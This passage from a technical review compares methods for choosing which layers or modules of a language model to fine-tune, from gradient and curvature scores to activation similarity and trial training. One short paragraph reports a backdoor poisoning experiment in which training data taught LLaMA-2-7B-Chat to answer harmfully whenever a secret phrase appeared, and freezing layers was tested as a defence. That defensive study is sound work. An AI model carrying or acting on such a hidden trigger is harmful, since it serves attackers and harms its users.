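| Part of that change still missing after 100 steps at learning rate 1 | 0% | 37% |
| Loss added by gradient noise of variance 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

If the weights can move a distance of only 1, the weak direction gives a gain of 0.095 instead of 0.5. Xu and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind for any limit on how far the weights can move.

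The last row follows from their formula for noise, in which gradient noise of variance γ_i along direction i adds γ_i/(2λ_i) to the expected loss. In the weak direction of the example, this cancels the whole gain. But dividing by λ_i amplifies noise in weak directions only if the noise doesn't shrink along with the features, as would be the case for rounding errors of a fixed size. Independent label errors are multiplied by the features in the gradient, so their variance there is proportional to λ_i, and the λ_i cancels. Without a ridge, label noise therefore adds the same amount to the expected loss in every direction the layer fits.

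Xu and colleagues summarise a layer's conditioning by its activation energy, the average of the λ_i, or equivalently the mean squared size of a feature. Low energy means that many eigenvalues are small, but not necessarily that they are unequal. If a layer's eigenvalues are all 0.01, plain gradient descent needs only a higher learning rate. A layer with high energy can also be poorly conditioned, as in the Qwen3-8B module where a single channel supplies nearly all the input.

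Effective rank measures conditioning more directly. It estimates how many directions share the variance and doesn't change if all eigenvalues grow by the same factor.

### The depth profile in GPT-2

Inverting C_l is impractical for a large layer, so the practical score replaces the whole matrix with one average:

score = average gradient norm / √(average squared length of the features)

Xu and colleagues computed this score for GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large on three datasets for turning structured data into sentences. In every case, the score fell steadily from the input towards the output, while activation energy rose. Early layers therefore seemed to have the most error to correct and the weakest features for correcting it. The layers with the highest scores also had the lowest effective rank and the steepest fall in eigenvalues, which is better evidence of poor conditioning than their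 low energy. LLaMA2-7B and Qwen3-8B had the same overall profile.

Part of this trend comes from how the score is defined. The score divides by the square root of a quantity that rises with depth, so it would fall with depth even if every layer had the same gradient. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's early layers had the smallest raw gradients, so their high scores must come from the division.

Replacing the covariance with its average eigenvalue also loses information about which directions the error lies in. Suppose a layer has two features with eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01, and a gradient of 0.1 along the weak one. The true gain is 0.5, but dividing by the average eigenvalue gives 0.005. The score is therefore a poor measure of correctable error, though it may better predict what a short training run can achieve, because it gives little weight to errors that training corrects slowly.

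The numerator loses information too, because the main formula averages the gradient norms of individual examples. In the earlier example of large gradients with little to gain, this formula gives both layers a score of 0.9, although one layer can remove about 1% of the squared error and the other about 99%. The algorithm in the same paper's appendix instead uses the gradient over the whole sample, which distinguishes the two layers.

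The ranking of layers was fairly stable across adapter ranks. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.96 between adapters of rank 4 and rank 8, but fell as low as 0.58 between rank 1 and rank 4. Xu and colleagues interpret the greater agreement at higher ranks as convergence to the true correctable error. A simpler explanation is that a LoRA adapter's first gradient passes through a random matrix, and a higher rank averages out more of that randomness.

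### Three layers, two of them nearly interchangeable

Suppose each of three layers has one weight and a curvature of 1. Their gradients are 1, 1 and 0.8. Layers 1 and 2 have a coupling of 0.9, meaning that the entry of H linking them is 0.9, and layer 3 is independent of both. The gains are:

| Trained layers | Sum of single gains | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
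| 1 and 2 | 1.0 | 0.526 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.32 | 0.846 |

Ranking by single gains would pick layers 1 and 2. For that pair, H_A has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and the gain is ½ × (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9)/(1 − 0.81) = 0.526. Adding layer 2 to layer 1 contributes only 0.026. Layer 3 has the smallest single gain but contributes 0.32, because it corrects an error that the others can't.

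Layers 1 and 2 also need smaller steps when trained together. If each takes the step of size 1 that would be best if it were trained alone, they overshoot and the loss falls by only 0.1, less than either layer achieves alone. Halving both steps reduces the loss by 0.525, almost the maximum.

Freezing one layer at a time gives a different measure of importance. Starting with all three layers trainable, freezing either layer 1 or layer 2 worsens the result by only 0.026, but freezing both worsens it by 0.526. Xu and colleagues give a lower bound on how much freezing one layer worsens the result, based on that layer's gradient and the most that the other layers could compensate for. The bound is zero for layers 1 and 2. For layer 3 it is 0.32, which is exactly how much freezing that layer worsens the result.

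Coupling can also increase the joint gain. If the gradients of layers 1 and 2 were 1 and −1, their single gains would still be 0.5 each, but the joint gain would be 10. The error then lies along the small difference between the two layers' effects, and neither layer can produce that difference alone. Correcting the error takes weight changes of 10 and −10, which may move the weights too far from their pretrained values for the quadratic approximation to hold.

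### The guarantee for a set

To measure coupling in a whole set, Xu and colleagues split H_A into D, which contains each layer's own block, and E, which contains the blocks linking different layers. They rescale E to M = D^(−1/2) E D^(−1/2), so that every layer has unit curvature. The coupling ρ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of M. (This ρ is unrelated to the eigenvalue ratio in the smallest-ratio rule.)

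Since H_A = D^(1/2)(I + M)D^(1/2), writing v = D^(−1/2)g_A gives

gain(A) = ½ vᵀ(I + M)⁻¹v

The sum of the single gains is ½‖v‖². The eigenvalues of I + M lie between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ, so if ρ is below 1, those of its inverse lie between 1/(1 + ρ) and 1/(1 − ρ). Therefore

(sum of single gains)/(1 + ρ) ≤ gain(A) ≤ (sum of single gains)/(1 − ρ)

The theorem includes only the lower limit, but its proof also gives the upper one. The pair with coupling 0.9 reaches the lower limit, a gain of 0.526, when the gradients are 1 and 1, and the upper limit, a gain of 10, when they are 1 and −1.

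With ρ below 1, a set always achieves at least half the sum of its single gains. But ρ can easily reach 1 or more in larger sets. For example, three layers with pairwise couplings of 0.9 have ρ = 1.8. The lower limit still holds, but it guarantees only 36% of the sum, barely more than the 33% that any one layer would achieve alone if all three had equal gains.

If the error pointed in a random direction, the joint gain of two layers with equal curvature would exceed the sum of their single gains as often as it fell short, and the two would be equal on average, however strong the coupling. This no longer holds when the layers are chosen for having the highest single gains. Two positively coupled layers have a large sum of single gains mainly when their gradients agree, and they then correct the same error, so their joint gain tends to be less than the sum.

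### Coupled layers have overlapping kernels

The tangent kernel describes the same effect on the training examples. With a ridge σ, and half the sum of squared errors as the loss, the gain becomes

gain(A) = ½ rᵀK_A(K_A + σI)⁻¹r

where K_A is the sum of the chosen layers' kernels and r the residual labels. This gain counts the ridge penalty as part of the loss.

Suppose the two-review example has residual labels (1, 0), σ = 0.1 and three candidate layers. Two layers have the kernel S_1, which strengthens the shared pattern, and one has S_2, which strengthens the opposed pattern. Trained alone, each S_1 layer gives a gain of 0.244 and the S_2 layer gives 0.227. Training the two S_1 layers together raises the gain only to 0.247, because the second adds no new pattern, but training one S_1 layer with the S_2 layer raises it to 0.471.

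Without a ridge, the coupling of two layers is the cosine of the smallest angle between the spaces spanned by their kernels' eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. It is 0 if the spaces are perpendicular and 1 if they share a direction. The spaces of neighbouring transformer layers probably overlap a good deal, because each layer adds its output to a running vector. Neighbours therefore receive similar activations and backpropagated signals, the two factors that Lou and colleagues use to describe a layer kernel.

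When the training set is small, layers can overlap completely in what they can fit. If a layer has more weights than there are examples and its kernel has no zero eigenvalues, that layer alone can fit any labels in the linearised model. *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent* (Karakida and Osawa, 2020) proves that this holds for every layer of very wide networks with random weights. If its training method, which rescales each step by the curvature, ignores the links between layers, each of the L layers takes a step large enough to remove the whole training error, so the steps have to be divided by L.

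The layers are still not interchangeable on new data. In Karakida and Osawa's formulas, the version that omits the links between layers averages the predictions of the individual layers' kernels, and this average generally differs from the prediction of the summed kernel. A ridge also keeps the layers distinguishable on the training set by giving weak directions less weight than strong ones. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by defining their loss over all possible examples and assuming that every layer's own curvature matrix is invertible.

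Coupling can also be strong where activations are weak. Two features that each have variance 0.01 and have a covariance of 0.009 have a coupling of 0.9, despite the small covariance. Xu and colleagues prove a lower bound on coupling based on this effect. GPT-2's low-energy early layers could therefore be strongly coupled, but the bound doesn't show that they are.

### The case for spreading layers over depth

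If neighbouring layers overlap more than distant ones, spacing out the trained layers lowers ρ and raises the guaranteed share of the single gains. Suppose every layer has unit curvature, and the coupling is 0.5 between neighbours and halves with each further layer of distance. Training three layers with gradients of size 1 then gives:

| Trained layers | ρ | Guaranteed share | Gain with gradients 1, 1, 1 | Gain with gradients 1, −1, 1 |
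|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.84 | 54% | 0.83 | 3.50 |
| 1, 5 and 9 | 0.09 | 92% | 1.38 | 1.63 |

The single-layer gains add up to 1.5 in every case. Spreading the layers out helps when their gradients agree, but hurts when neighbouring gradients have opposite signs. Spreading "improves quadratic gain" according to the theorem's title, but the theorem proves only that less coupling gives a better lower bound. That bound also depends on the single-layer gains, so a spread set with much less correctable error can have a worse guarantee than a block of neighbouring layers.

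Xu and colleagues infer from the accuracy of different placements that coupling in GPT-2 is probably weak, which fits poorly with using coupling to justify spreading. If ρ is close to zero for every set, the guaranteed share is already close to 100%, and spreading can hardly improve it. The theoretical case for spreading depends on strong coupling between neighbouring layers and weak coupling between distant ones. They assume this decay but do not measure ρ.

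*TWLA* (2026), which is about storing a model's numbers at lower precision, derives that the interaction between errors in two layers shrinks geometrically with the distance between them. The derivation assumes that a small disturbance fades by at least a fixed proportion at each layer it passes through. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the running vector and passes on the sum, so a disturbance need not fade. The very wide networks of Karakida and Osawa are a counterexample to this decay on the training set, because all pairs of layers overlap completely at any distance.

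### Measurements of coupling

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found strong links between layers. They multiplied the Hessian by a random weight change and compared the result in each layer with what that layer's own block would give. For Qwen-0.6B, which has 28 layers, the relative error averaged 0.94 and the cosine similarity 0.31, whereas with no links between layers they would be 0 and 1. If the own-block and cross-layer parts of the result are roughly perpendicular, as they should be on average for a random direction, the typical block linking two layers is about half as large as a layer's own block, and each layer has 27 such blocks.

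For a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion weights, fine-tuned on programming, the relative error was 1.21 and the cosine similarity was 0.004. Granziol and Juarev take this as evidence of even stronger coupling, but numerical noise may be part of the explanation. The method subtracts two nearly equal gradients, which magnifies small errors. An exact calculation should leave some similarity, because a layer's own block contributes to both sides of the comparison, but the reported values are what two unrelated vectors would give.

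*CommuteProp* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for Qwen2.5-1.5B, using individual entries of the Hessian. The median entry linking different blocks was 7% of the median entry within a block. For the largest entries, the paper gives a ratio of 0.39, but its printed values give 0.52. Small entries can still add up to strong coupling. If two layers have 100 weights each, with unit curvature and no links within a layer, entries of 0.009 between every pair of weights across the two layers produce a coupling of 0.9. *CommuteProp* uses single entries because measuring the strength of whole blocks would take too much computation at this scale.

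*Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that training shrinks the parts of the Hessian that link different layers, so training may reduce the coupling between them. However, *Gathering and Exploiting Higher-Order Information when Training Large Structured Models* (2023) found that ignoring interactions between layers made a curvature-based training method slower or less stable on two small image networks.

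Other experiments damage several parts of a model at once and compare the harm with the sum of the separate harms. Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, did this with four language models by storing weights at low precision or setting half of them to zero. When they damaged one attention module and one feed-forward module together, the harm exceeded this sum most if the attention module was the value projection, as they had predicted from an approximate curvature matrix. After they damaged all the feed-forward modules, fine-tuning the value projections repaired more of the damage than fine-tuning the query or key projections.

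This fits the idea that coupled modules can compensate for one another. But the value projection also had some of the highest curvature and sensitivity of its own, so it might have been the best module to train even without coupling. The experiments changed the same type of module in nearly every layer at once, so they don't show how coupling varies with distance. Yusupov and colleagues also found a case where the local approximation failed. Damaging the output projection and a feed-forward module together caused much more harm than expected from the small curvature values, perhaps because the change was too large for a quadratic approximation.

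The sign of the interactions also matters, because they can cancel or reinforce each other, and a single coupling strength such as ρ does not capture this difference. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) removed parts of the weights of five small transformers. On the output scale, the median size was 0.31 for interactions within layers and 0.59 for interactions between layers, but the median total was only 0.30 because the two often partly cancelled.

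None of these experiments measures ρ for sets of layers at different distances. Layer kernels allow a test that takes less compute and needs no Hessian. A twelve-layer model has 66 pairs of layers, and the kernel formula gives the joint gain of each pair from kernels that an engineer may already have computed. Dividing each joint gain by the sum of the two single gains, then plotting this ratio against the distance between the layers, would show whether neighbours duplicate each other on a given task.

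The same formula can be used to choose layers one at a time, by adding the layer that raises the joint gain most at each step. In the three-layer example, this procedure adds layer 1 or 2 first and then layer 3. As with the earlier kernel scores, adding a layer never lowers the gain, so the gain cannot be used to decide how many layers to choose.

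## Choosing layers from activations alone

Gradient scores need a backward pass, which takes extra memory to store activations from the forward pass. Several recent methods avoid this by running the pretrained model forward on some of the task's inputs and ranking layers or modules by their activations, usually without labels.

Each transformer layer adds its output to the running vector of each word. *Where to Adapt Matters* measures how far this addition turns the vector:

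s_l = average over inputs of (h_{l−1} · h_l) / (‖h_{l−1}‖ ‖h_l‖)

Here h_{l−1} and h_l are the running vectors before and after layer l, at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the input. The score s_l is a cosine similarity, so a value of 1 means the layer leaves the vector's direction unchanged. The method, LS-LoRA, puts adapters in every layer with s_l below 0.85 and freezes the others. Scoring all layers of Llama-3.2-3B on 100 training inputs takes 2.8 seconds.

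### Why a turn in the running vector might matter

The case for LS-LoRA is that cosine similarity can stand in for the empirical Fisher score, the average squared gradient. A theorem connects the two:

Fisher score of layer l ≥ A_l (1 − s_l)

A layer that turns the running vector through a large angle must have added a long vector to it. Scaling up the layer's last weight matrix by 1% makes the added vector 1% longer. If the log-likelihood of the correct answer depends on the added vector, this small change in the weights has a large effect, so the gradient is large.

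The theorem assumes that the log-likelihood responds to the layer's addition with an average strength of at least κ_l, and that a single change to the weights roughly reproduces the addition's effect on every example. The constant A_l grows with κ_l and with the length of the running vectors, and shrinks as the layer's weights become larger or more numerous. All of these can differ between layers, so the layer with the lowest similarity may not have the highest Fisher score. The labels affect the result only through κ_l, which LS-LoRA does not measure.

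The measured rank correlations between similarity and Fisher score are strong:

| Task | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.82 | −0.84 | −0.89 | −0.85 |
| Programming | −0.76 | −0.82 | −0.86 | −0.91 |

Part of this agreement may come from depth alone. In the Llama models, Fisher scores are high near the input, fall with depth and rise again in the last layers, while similarity follows roughly the opposite pattern. Neighbouring layers also have similar values, so the published p-values, which were calculated as if each layer were an independent observation, are too small.

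A small example shows how the score can fail. Suppose the running vector is (1, 0, 0) and the head's output is 100 times the second entry. Layer A adds (0, 0.01, 0), which raises the output from 0 to 1 but leaves the cosine similarity at 0.99995. Layer B then adds (0, 0, 1), which lowers the similarity to 0.71 and doesn't affect the output. LS-LoRA would train layer B and freeze layer A.

In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove that this can happen in a transformer. For any dataset with distinct inputs, they construct a model whose accuracy falls from perfect to zero when the layer that turns the vector least is removed. They also removed layers one at a time from three language models and measured accuracy on ten datasets. The correlation between how much a layer turns the vector and the change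 in accuracy after removing it was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo barely turns the vector, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average.

These correlations exclude the first two and last two layers, which Hinostroza and colleagues regard as obvious outliers. One reason the Fisher correlations are stronger may be that they include these layers. Removing a layer is also a much larger change than fine-tuning it. When the team removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B's layers and then fine-tuned the rest with LoRA, choosing the layers to remove at random worked nearly as well as choosing them carefully.

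### What LS-LoRA learns and what it preserves

The main experiments trained four models on mathematics, then tested them on three mathematics benchmarks and three multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning. The randomly chosen set had the same number of layers as the set used by LS-LoRA.

| Model | Mathematics: all layers | Random | LS-LoRA | Commonsense: before training | All layers | Random | LS-LoRA |
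|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.8 | 51.4 | 52.2 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8 | 65.3 | 66.9 | 59.1 | 43.8 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.0 | 64.3 | 64.8 | 32.0 | 25.4 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.4 | 55.7 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 46.2 |

LS-LoRA scored highest in mathematics on every model, but only by 0.4 to 1.1 points over the better alternative, and no spread over repeated runs is reported. The differences in commonsense are much larger. On Llama-3.2-3B, LS-LoRA gained 14.3 points over training all layers, but training random layers gained 12.9, so most of the benefit there comes from training fewer layers. On Mistral-7B, LS-LoRA gained 9.2 points and random layers only 1.5, which is better evidence for the selection criterion itself.

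The commonsense scores of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B are harder to interpret. Before training, both models scored only slightly above the roughly 28% that guessing would give. When Llama-3-8B was trained on programming instead, with adapters in all layers, its commonsense score rose from 32.0 to 61.7. The model probably learned to give its answers in the expected form, since programming examples are unlikely to have taught it that much about everyday life. A drop in either model's score may therefore not mean lost knowledge.

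After training on programming, LS-LoRA's average score on HumanEval+ was 0.1 to 1.6 points higher than when all layers were trained, and its commonsense score was 1.2 to 6.2 points higher. In all eight combinations of model and task, it also preserved more commonsense ability than two methods that penalise changes to the weights. One of them, L2-SP, penalises distance from the pretrained weights. After mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B, L2-SP scored 52.5 on commonsense, lower than training randomly chosen layers did.

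Changing the adapter's starting values had about as much effect as choosing layers. PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that starts its adapters from the directions each weight matrix stretches most. With PiSSA in every layer, Llama-3.2-3B scored 66.2 on mathematics and 59.0 on commonsense reasoning, close to LS-LoRA's 66.9 and 58.1. Combining PiSSA with the similarity rule raised the scores to 67.6 and 64.7.

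### Comparing inputs with one another

Cosine similarity compares each input's vector before and after a layer. Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, instead compare the relationships between inputs. They take a sample of inputs and tabulate how similar their running vectors are to one another, once before the layer and once after it. They then centre both tables and measure how well they agree using centred kernel alignment (CKA), the kind of measure that Lou and colleagues use to compare a layer kernel with the labels. They define a layer's importance as 1 − CKA and add adapters to the most important half of the layers.

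If a layer adds the same vector to every input, the cosine similarity can fall a lot, but CKA stays at 1 because centring removes the shift. CKA therefore responds only to changes in how the model distinguishes inputs.

Centring also creates an error in the first layer of models such as RoBERTa. Ogawa and colleagues use the vector of a special token that begins every input. Before the first layer, this vector is the same for every input, so centring turns it into zeros and the first layer always appears to have maximum importance. They therefore exclude that layer. The same error would occur when using the last token's vector if every prompt ended with the same token.

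On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, adapting half the layers instead of all of them lowered the average score from 88.5 to 88.2 for DeBERTa-v3-base and from 87.2 to 84.7 for RoBERTa-base. More than half of RoBERTa's drop comes from one task, RTE, where the score fell from 86.6 to 74.5. The scores for adapting all layers come from earlier papers, so different training settings may explain part of the gap. In the paper's own RoBERTa runs, the average was 83.7 with three layers adapted, 84.7 with six and 85.0 with nine.

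Choosing the same number of layers by Fisher score gave 80.8 for DeBERTa and 84.2 for RoBERTa, both lower than the results from choosing by CKA. This weakens the argument for LS-LoRA, because even a perfect substitute for the Fisher score might not choose the best layers.

For larger models, the team also tried simply adapting the middle half of the layers:

| Model | Layers with LoRA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
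|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | All | 42.9 | 5.5 | 18.4 | 35.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | CKA half | 47.3 | 6.5 | 21.8 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Middle half | 45.3 | 6.6 | 23.8 | 35.8 |
| Mistral-7B | All | 69.5 | 20.1 | 43.8 | 58.5 |
| Mistral-7B | CKA half | 72.8 | 20.9 | 48.2 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Middle half | 72.0 | 20.7 | 40.6 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-7B | All | 75.1 | 30.4 | 53.7 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | CKA half | 74.6 | 28.6 | 51.6 | 62.1 |
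| Gemma-7B | Middle half | 76.7 | 29.0 | 50.2 | 64.8 |

The scores for all layers again come from an earlier paper, so the comparison with the middle half is more reliable. When the same tests with PiSSA are included, the layers chosen by CKA beat the middle half in 13 of 24 comparisons and scored about half a point higher on average. Their largest lead, 7.6 points on HumanEval with Mistral-7B, came where the middle half did unusually badly. These results are stronger evidence for adapting half the layers than for using CKA to choose them.

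### Which layers fine-tuning relies on

CKA may be better at predicting where fine-tuning makes its important changes. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) used CKA to compare each layer's activations with those of its neighbours before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned every layer, restored the pretrained weights of a few consecutive layers at a time, and measured how much the loss rose. In five instruction-tuned models, restoring the layers with the lowest CKA generally raised the loss most, with rank correlations from −0.51 to −0.97 over five datasets. For the base LLaMA-2-7B, the correlations were between −0.31 and 0.15, so the method may not work on base models.

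The layers that change most when all layers train may not be the best ones to train alone. Liu and colleagues tested this by training only five layers of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. On two datasets, training the five layers with the lowest CKA reduced the test loss faster over the first 50 steps than training the five with the highest, and came close to the results of training every layer.

They also tried freezing these layers to protect a model from harmful training data. The data trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase. The attack worked on 35.0% of test prompts when all layers were trained, 17.7% when the five highest-CKA layers were frozen and 9.0% when the five lowest-CKA layers were frozen.

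### Modules that respond weakly to the task

Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2025), in *PLoP*, choose types of module, such as all value projections, instead of layers. For a module with weight matrix W, they compute

score(W, x) = ‖Wz‖ / ‖Wz̃‖

where z is the module's input when the model reads x, and z̃ is a random vector of the same length. A score near 1 means that the module responds to the task's inputs about as strongly as to random noise. For example, suppose W stretches one direction by a factor of 2 and another by 1. It stretches random inputs by about 1.58, so an input along the first direction scores 1.26 and one along the second scores 0.63. PLoP averages the squared scores over inputs and over all modules of a type, then puts adapters on the types with the lowest averages, usually three of them.

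According to the theory, a training step changes Wz in a direction that depends on the gradient's signs. In a wide network with random starting weights, this direction is at first almost perpendicular to Wz, so the step makes Wz longer. The step barely changes the response to a random vector, so the score rises. For linear networks with one trainable matrix and one training example, Hayou and colleagues prove that the squared length of Wz grows roughly with the square of the number of steps early in training. In line with this theory, versions of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics or programming had higher scores than the general version.

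A high score may therefore show that a module has already adapted to similar inputs, which is why PLoP trains modules with low scores. But a module could also have a low score because it isn't useful for the task. The theorem doesn't establish which modules would gain most from more training, so the PLoP experiments also included the reverse rule, which trains the highest-scoring module types.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K after supervised training, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, well-formatted answers:

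| Modules with adapters | Qwen3-0.6B, supervised | Qwen3-1.7B, supervised | Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLoP | 63.8 | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| Reverse rule | 60.6 | 74.6 | 71.4 |
| Feed-forward | 63.3 | 75.0 | 73.6 |
| Query, key and value | 58.6 | 69.5 | 72.1 |
| All types | 62.4 | 73.9 | – |

PLoP and the feed-forward rule have about the same number of trainable weights here, while the reverse and attention rules have fewer. In the supervised runs, PLoP scored 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the feed-forward rule, a difference of five to seven of the test's 1,319 questions. The difference was larger in reinforcement learning, but the team used one learning rate for every placement in those runs. With equal numbers of trainable weights, PLoP still scored higher than the reverse rule, by 3.1 points in reinforcement learning and 0.6 in supervised training of the 1.7B model.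 When Hayou and colleagues used the same scores to choose layers, the results were inconsistent.

### Switching parts of the model off

A more direct test is to disable part of a layer and see how the model's prediction changes. In Adaptive-LoRA, Zuo and colleagues set the output of one layer's attention part to zero and record how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changes. They do the same for the feed-forward part, add the two changes and average the sum over about 30 inputs. This takes 20 to 62 seconds on one A100 processor. Because the measurement includes the effect of later layers, layer A in the earlier example would score high and layer B would score zero.

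Four models with up to 3 billion weights were 1.2 to 2.2 points more accurate on eight commonsense tests with adapters in about 30% of their layers than with adapters in all of them. Accuracy was equal for Qwen3-8B and 0.2 points lower for Qwen3-32B. On a test of Chinese instructions, however, training every layer worked better. Adaptive-LoRA with 12 of 36 layers had a perplexity 25% lower than random layers did (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better). Its perplexity was still about 12.3 according to the published figures, compared with 5.75 for all 36 layers.

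A selection method based on forward passes can also use labels. Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, divide a model into stages by cosine similarity. They then measure task accuracy with one stage at a time stored at low precision, and again with only that stage at full precision. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these tests selected the first two layers for GSM8K and a long middle stretch for three logic tasks. Training only the first two layers reached 74.0% on GSM8K, compared with 67.8% for LoRA in every layer.

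The selection was close. On the combined measure, the first two layers scored 3.1 points and the next stage scored 2.0. The underlying accuracies varied by about one to three points between runs, so Shao and colleagues may have found a good place to train partly by luck.

### When labels can be left out

A criterion that doesn't use labels chooses the same layers for any two tasks with the same inputs. The reversed-label image task in Lee and colleagues' experiments is one such case. Another would be classifying the same film reviews either by sentiment or by whether they mention the director. If the two tasks need different layers, the criterion must choose wrongly for at least one of them.

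The tangent kernel shows how well a label-free score could do at best. Layer l contributes rᵀS_l r to the speed of the first training step. If the residual labels r were independent, with mean zero and variance 1, the average contribution would be the trace of S_l. The trace is therefore a reasonable guess when nothing is known about the labels. Activation scores use even less information, because they leave out the backpropagated signals that the trace also depends on.

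Missing labels do little harm if the same layers matter for most tasks. In the instruction-trained models that Liu and colleagues studied, the layer rankings after fine-tuning had average correlations of 0.61 to 0.87 between datasets. Prompts for language models often state the task, so two tasks with different answers usually have different inputs. If the model already tends to prefer the correct answer, its own prediction can replace the label. In a check on 500 labelled examples, Zuo and colleagues found similar accuracy after training whether they had scored layers with the predicted token or the correct one.

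Scores can also reflect little of the task information in the inputs. For Llama-3.2-3B, the LS-LoRA ranking from a single mathematics problem had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from 1,000 problems. Hinostroza and colleagues found that cosine scores barely changed between datasets, even when the effect of removing a layer changed greatly. For example, removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on mathematical instructions and 1% on programming ones. Cosine scores therefore depend mostly on the pretrained model, and are likely to select mostly the same layers for mathematics and programming.

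## Choosing layers by trial training, and why the answer depends on the data

Kernel, gradient and activation scores are used to predict which layers would do well if trained. With enough computation, an engineer can instead train each candidate set of layers, measure its accuracy on held-out examples and keep the best. This accounts for the labels, the overlap between layers and any change in the kernel during training. It also shows how much the best layers depend on the task.

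### SubTuning

Kaplun, Gurevich and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, begin by training one part of a network at a time. Their main example is an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks of a few convolutional layers each. They train one block together with a new head, leave the other 15 at their pretrained weights, and repeat this for every block. They call the resulting 16 accuracies the finetuning profile.

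On CIFAR-10, blocks near the input tended to contribute least, but accuracy didn't always rise with depth. Training block 13 worked much better than training block 16, which is deeper and has many more weights. Within the same architecture, the relative contribution of each block also changed with the task and the pretraining method.

Kaplun and colleagues then trained all 120 pairs of blocks on CIFAR-10. The best pair was blocks 2 and 14, even though blocks near the input usually did poorly when trained alone. This is expected when layers are coupled, because a block that is weak by itself can correct an error that the other block can't.

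SubTuning selects blocks greedily, starting with the best single block. In each later round, it tries each remaining block in turn, training it together with those already chosen, and adds the one that raises validation accuracy most. It stops when the best gain falls below a threshold ε.

Choosing k of L blocks this way takes L + (L − 1) + ... + (L − k) trials, including a last round that finds no block worth adding. Choosing four blocks out of 16 therefore takes 70 trials, compared with 1,820 for testing every possible set of four. Kaplun and colleagues score each set by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data and validating on the rest, so 70 trials require 350 training runs. A greedy search for eight layers of a 28-layer language model, with the number fixed in advance, needs 196 trials instead of more than three million.

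A greedy search can miss layers that are useful only together. In the earlier example of two layers with a coupling of 0.9 and gradients of 1 and −1, each layer gives a gain of 0.5 alone, but the pair gives 10. If a third, independent layer gives a gain of 0.72, the search picks it first. Adding either of the others then raises the total by only 0.5, to 1.22. If the search requires each new layer to add at least 0.6, it stops after one layer and never tries the pair.

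### Does a smaller trainable set generalise better?

Kaplun and colleagues support SubTuning with a bound based on the linearised model. For full fine-tuning, the gap between training and test loss is at most of the order of √r Δ/√m, where r is the number of weights, Δ is the distance they move and m is the number of examples. For a greedy search that selects at most k of L layers, with r′ weights between them, the bound becomes

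√r′ Δ log(kL)/√m

Training 1% of the weights would therefore make the bound ten times smaller, apart from the logarithm. The logarithm appears because the same examples are used to choose the layers and to train them.

The factor √r comes from assuming that no entry of an output gradient exceeds 1, so the gradient's length is at most √r. The actual length can be much shorter, and its square is the diagonal entry of the tangent kernel. A module with few weights and very large gradients can therefore generalise worse than its size suggests. The comparison also assumes the same Δ for both trainable sets, although the weights in a smaller set may have to move further to fit the labels.

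The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that a search on m examples visits the same sets of layers as a search on unlimited data. This can fail when two candidates are nearly tied. Allowing for every possible set of up to k layers closes the gap and replaces the logarithm with a factor of about √(k log L), so the penalty for searching remains modest. However, the proof covers selection by training loss, and the experiments selected layers using held-out folds.

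### Results with few and many examples

The gains were largest with little data. Kaplun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, with these accuracies:

| Task | ResNet-50: head only | All layers | SubTuning | ViT-B/16: head only | All layers | SubTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 35.4 | 33.7 | 54.6 | 29.9 | 47.8 | 68.0 |
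| Flowers102 | 64.2 | 87.3 | 90.5 | 84.7 | 91.2 | 97.7 |
| Caltech101 | 67.1 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 72.7 | 80.7 | 86.5 |
| DMLab (simulated scenes) | 36.3 | 48.2 | 51.2 | 31.0 | 34.3 | 36.4 |

SubTuning beat both alternatives in all eight comparisons and led full fine-tuning by 2 to 21 points. Some of this lead may come from the learning rate. The transformer runs used a fixed rate of 0.001, ten times the rate used for the same model on full datasets, and a high rate can do more harm when every layer trains.

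With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, SubTuning and full fine-tuning performed similarly. The greedy search made these choices among ResNet-50's 16 blocks:

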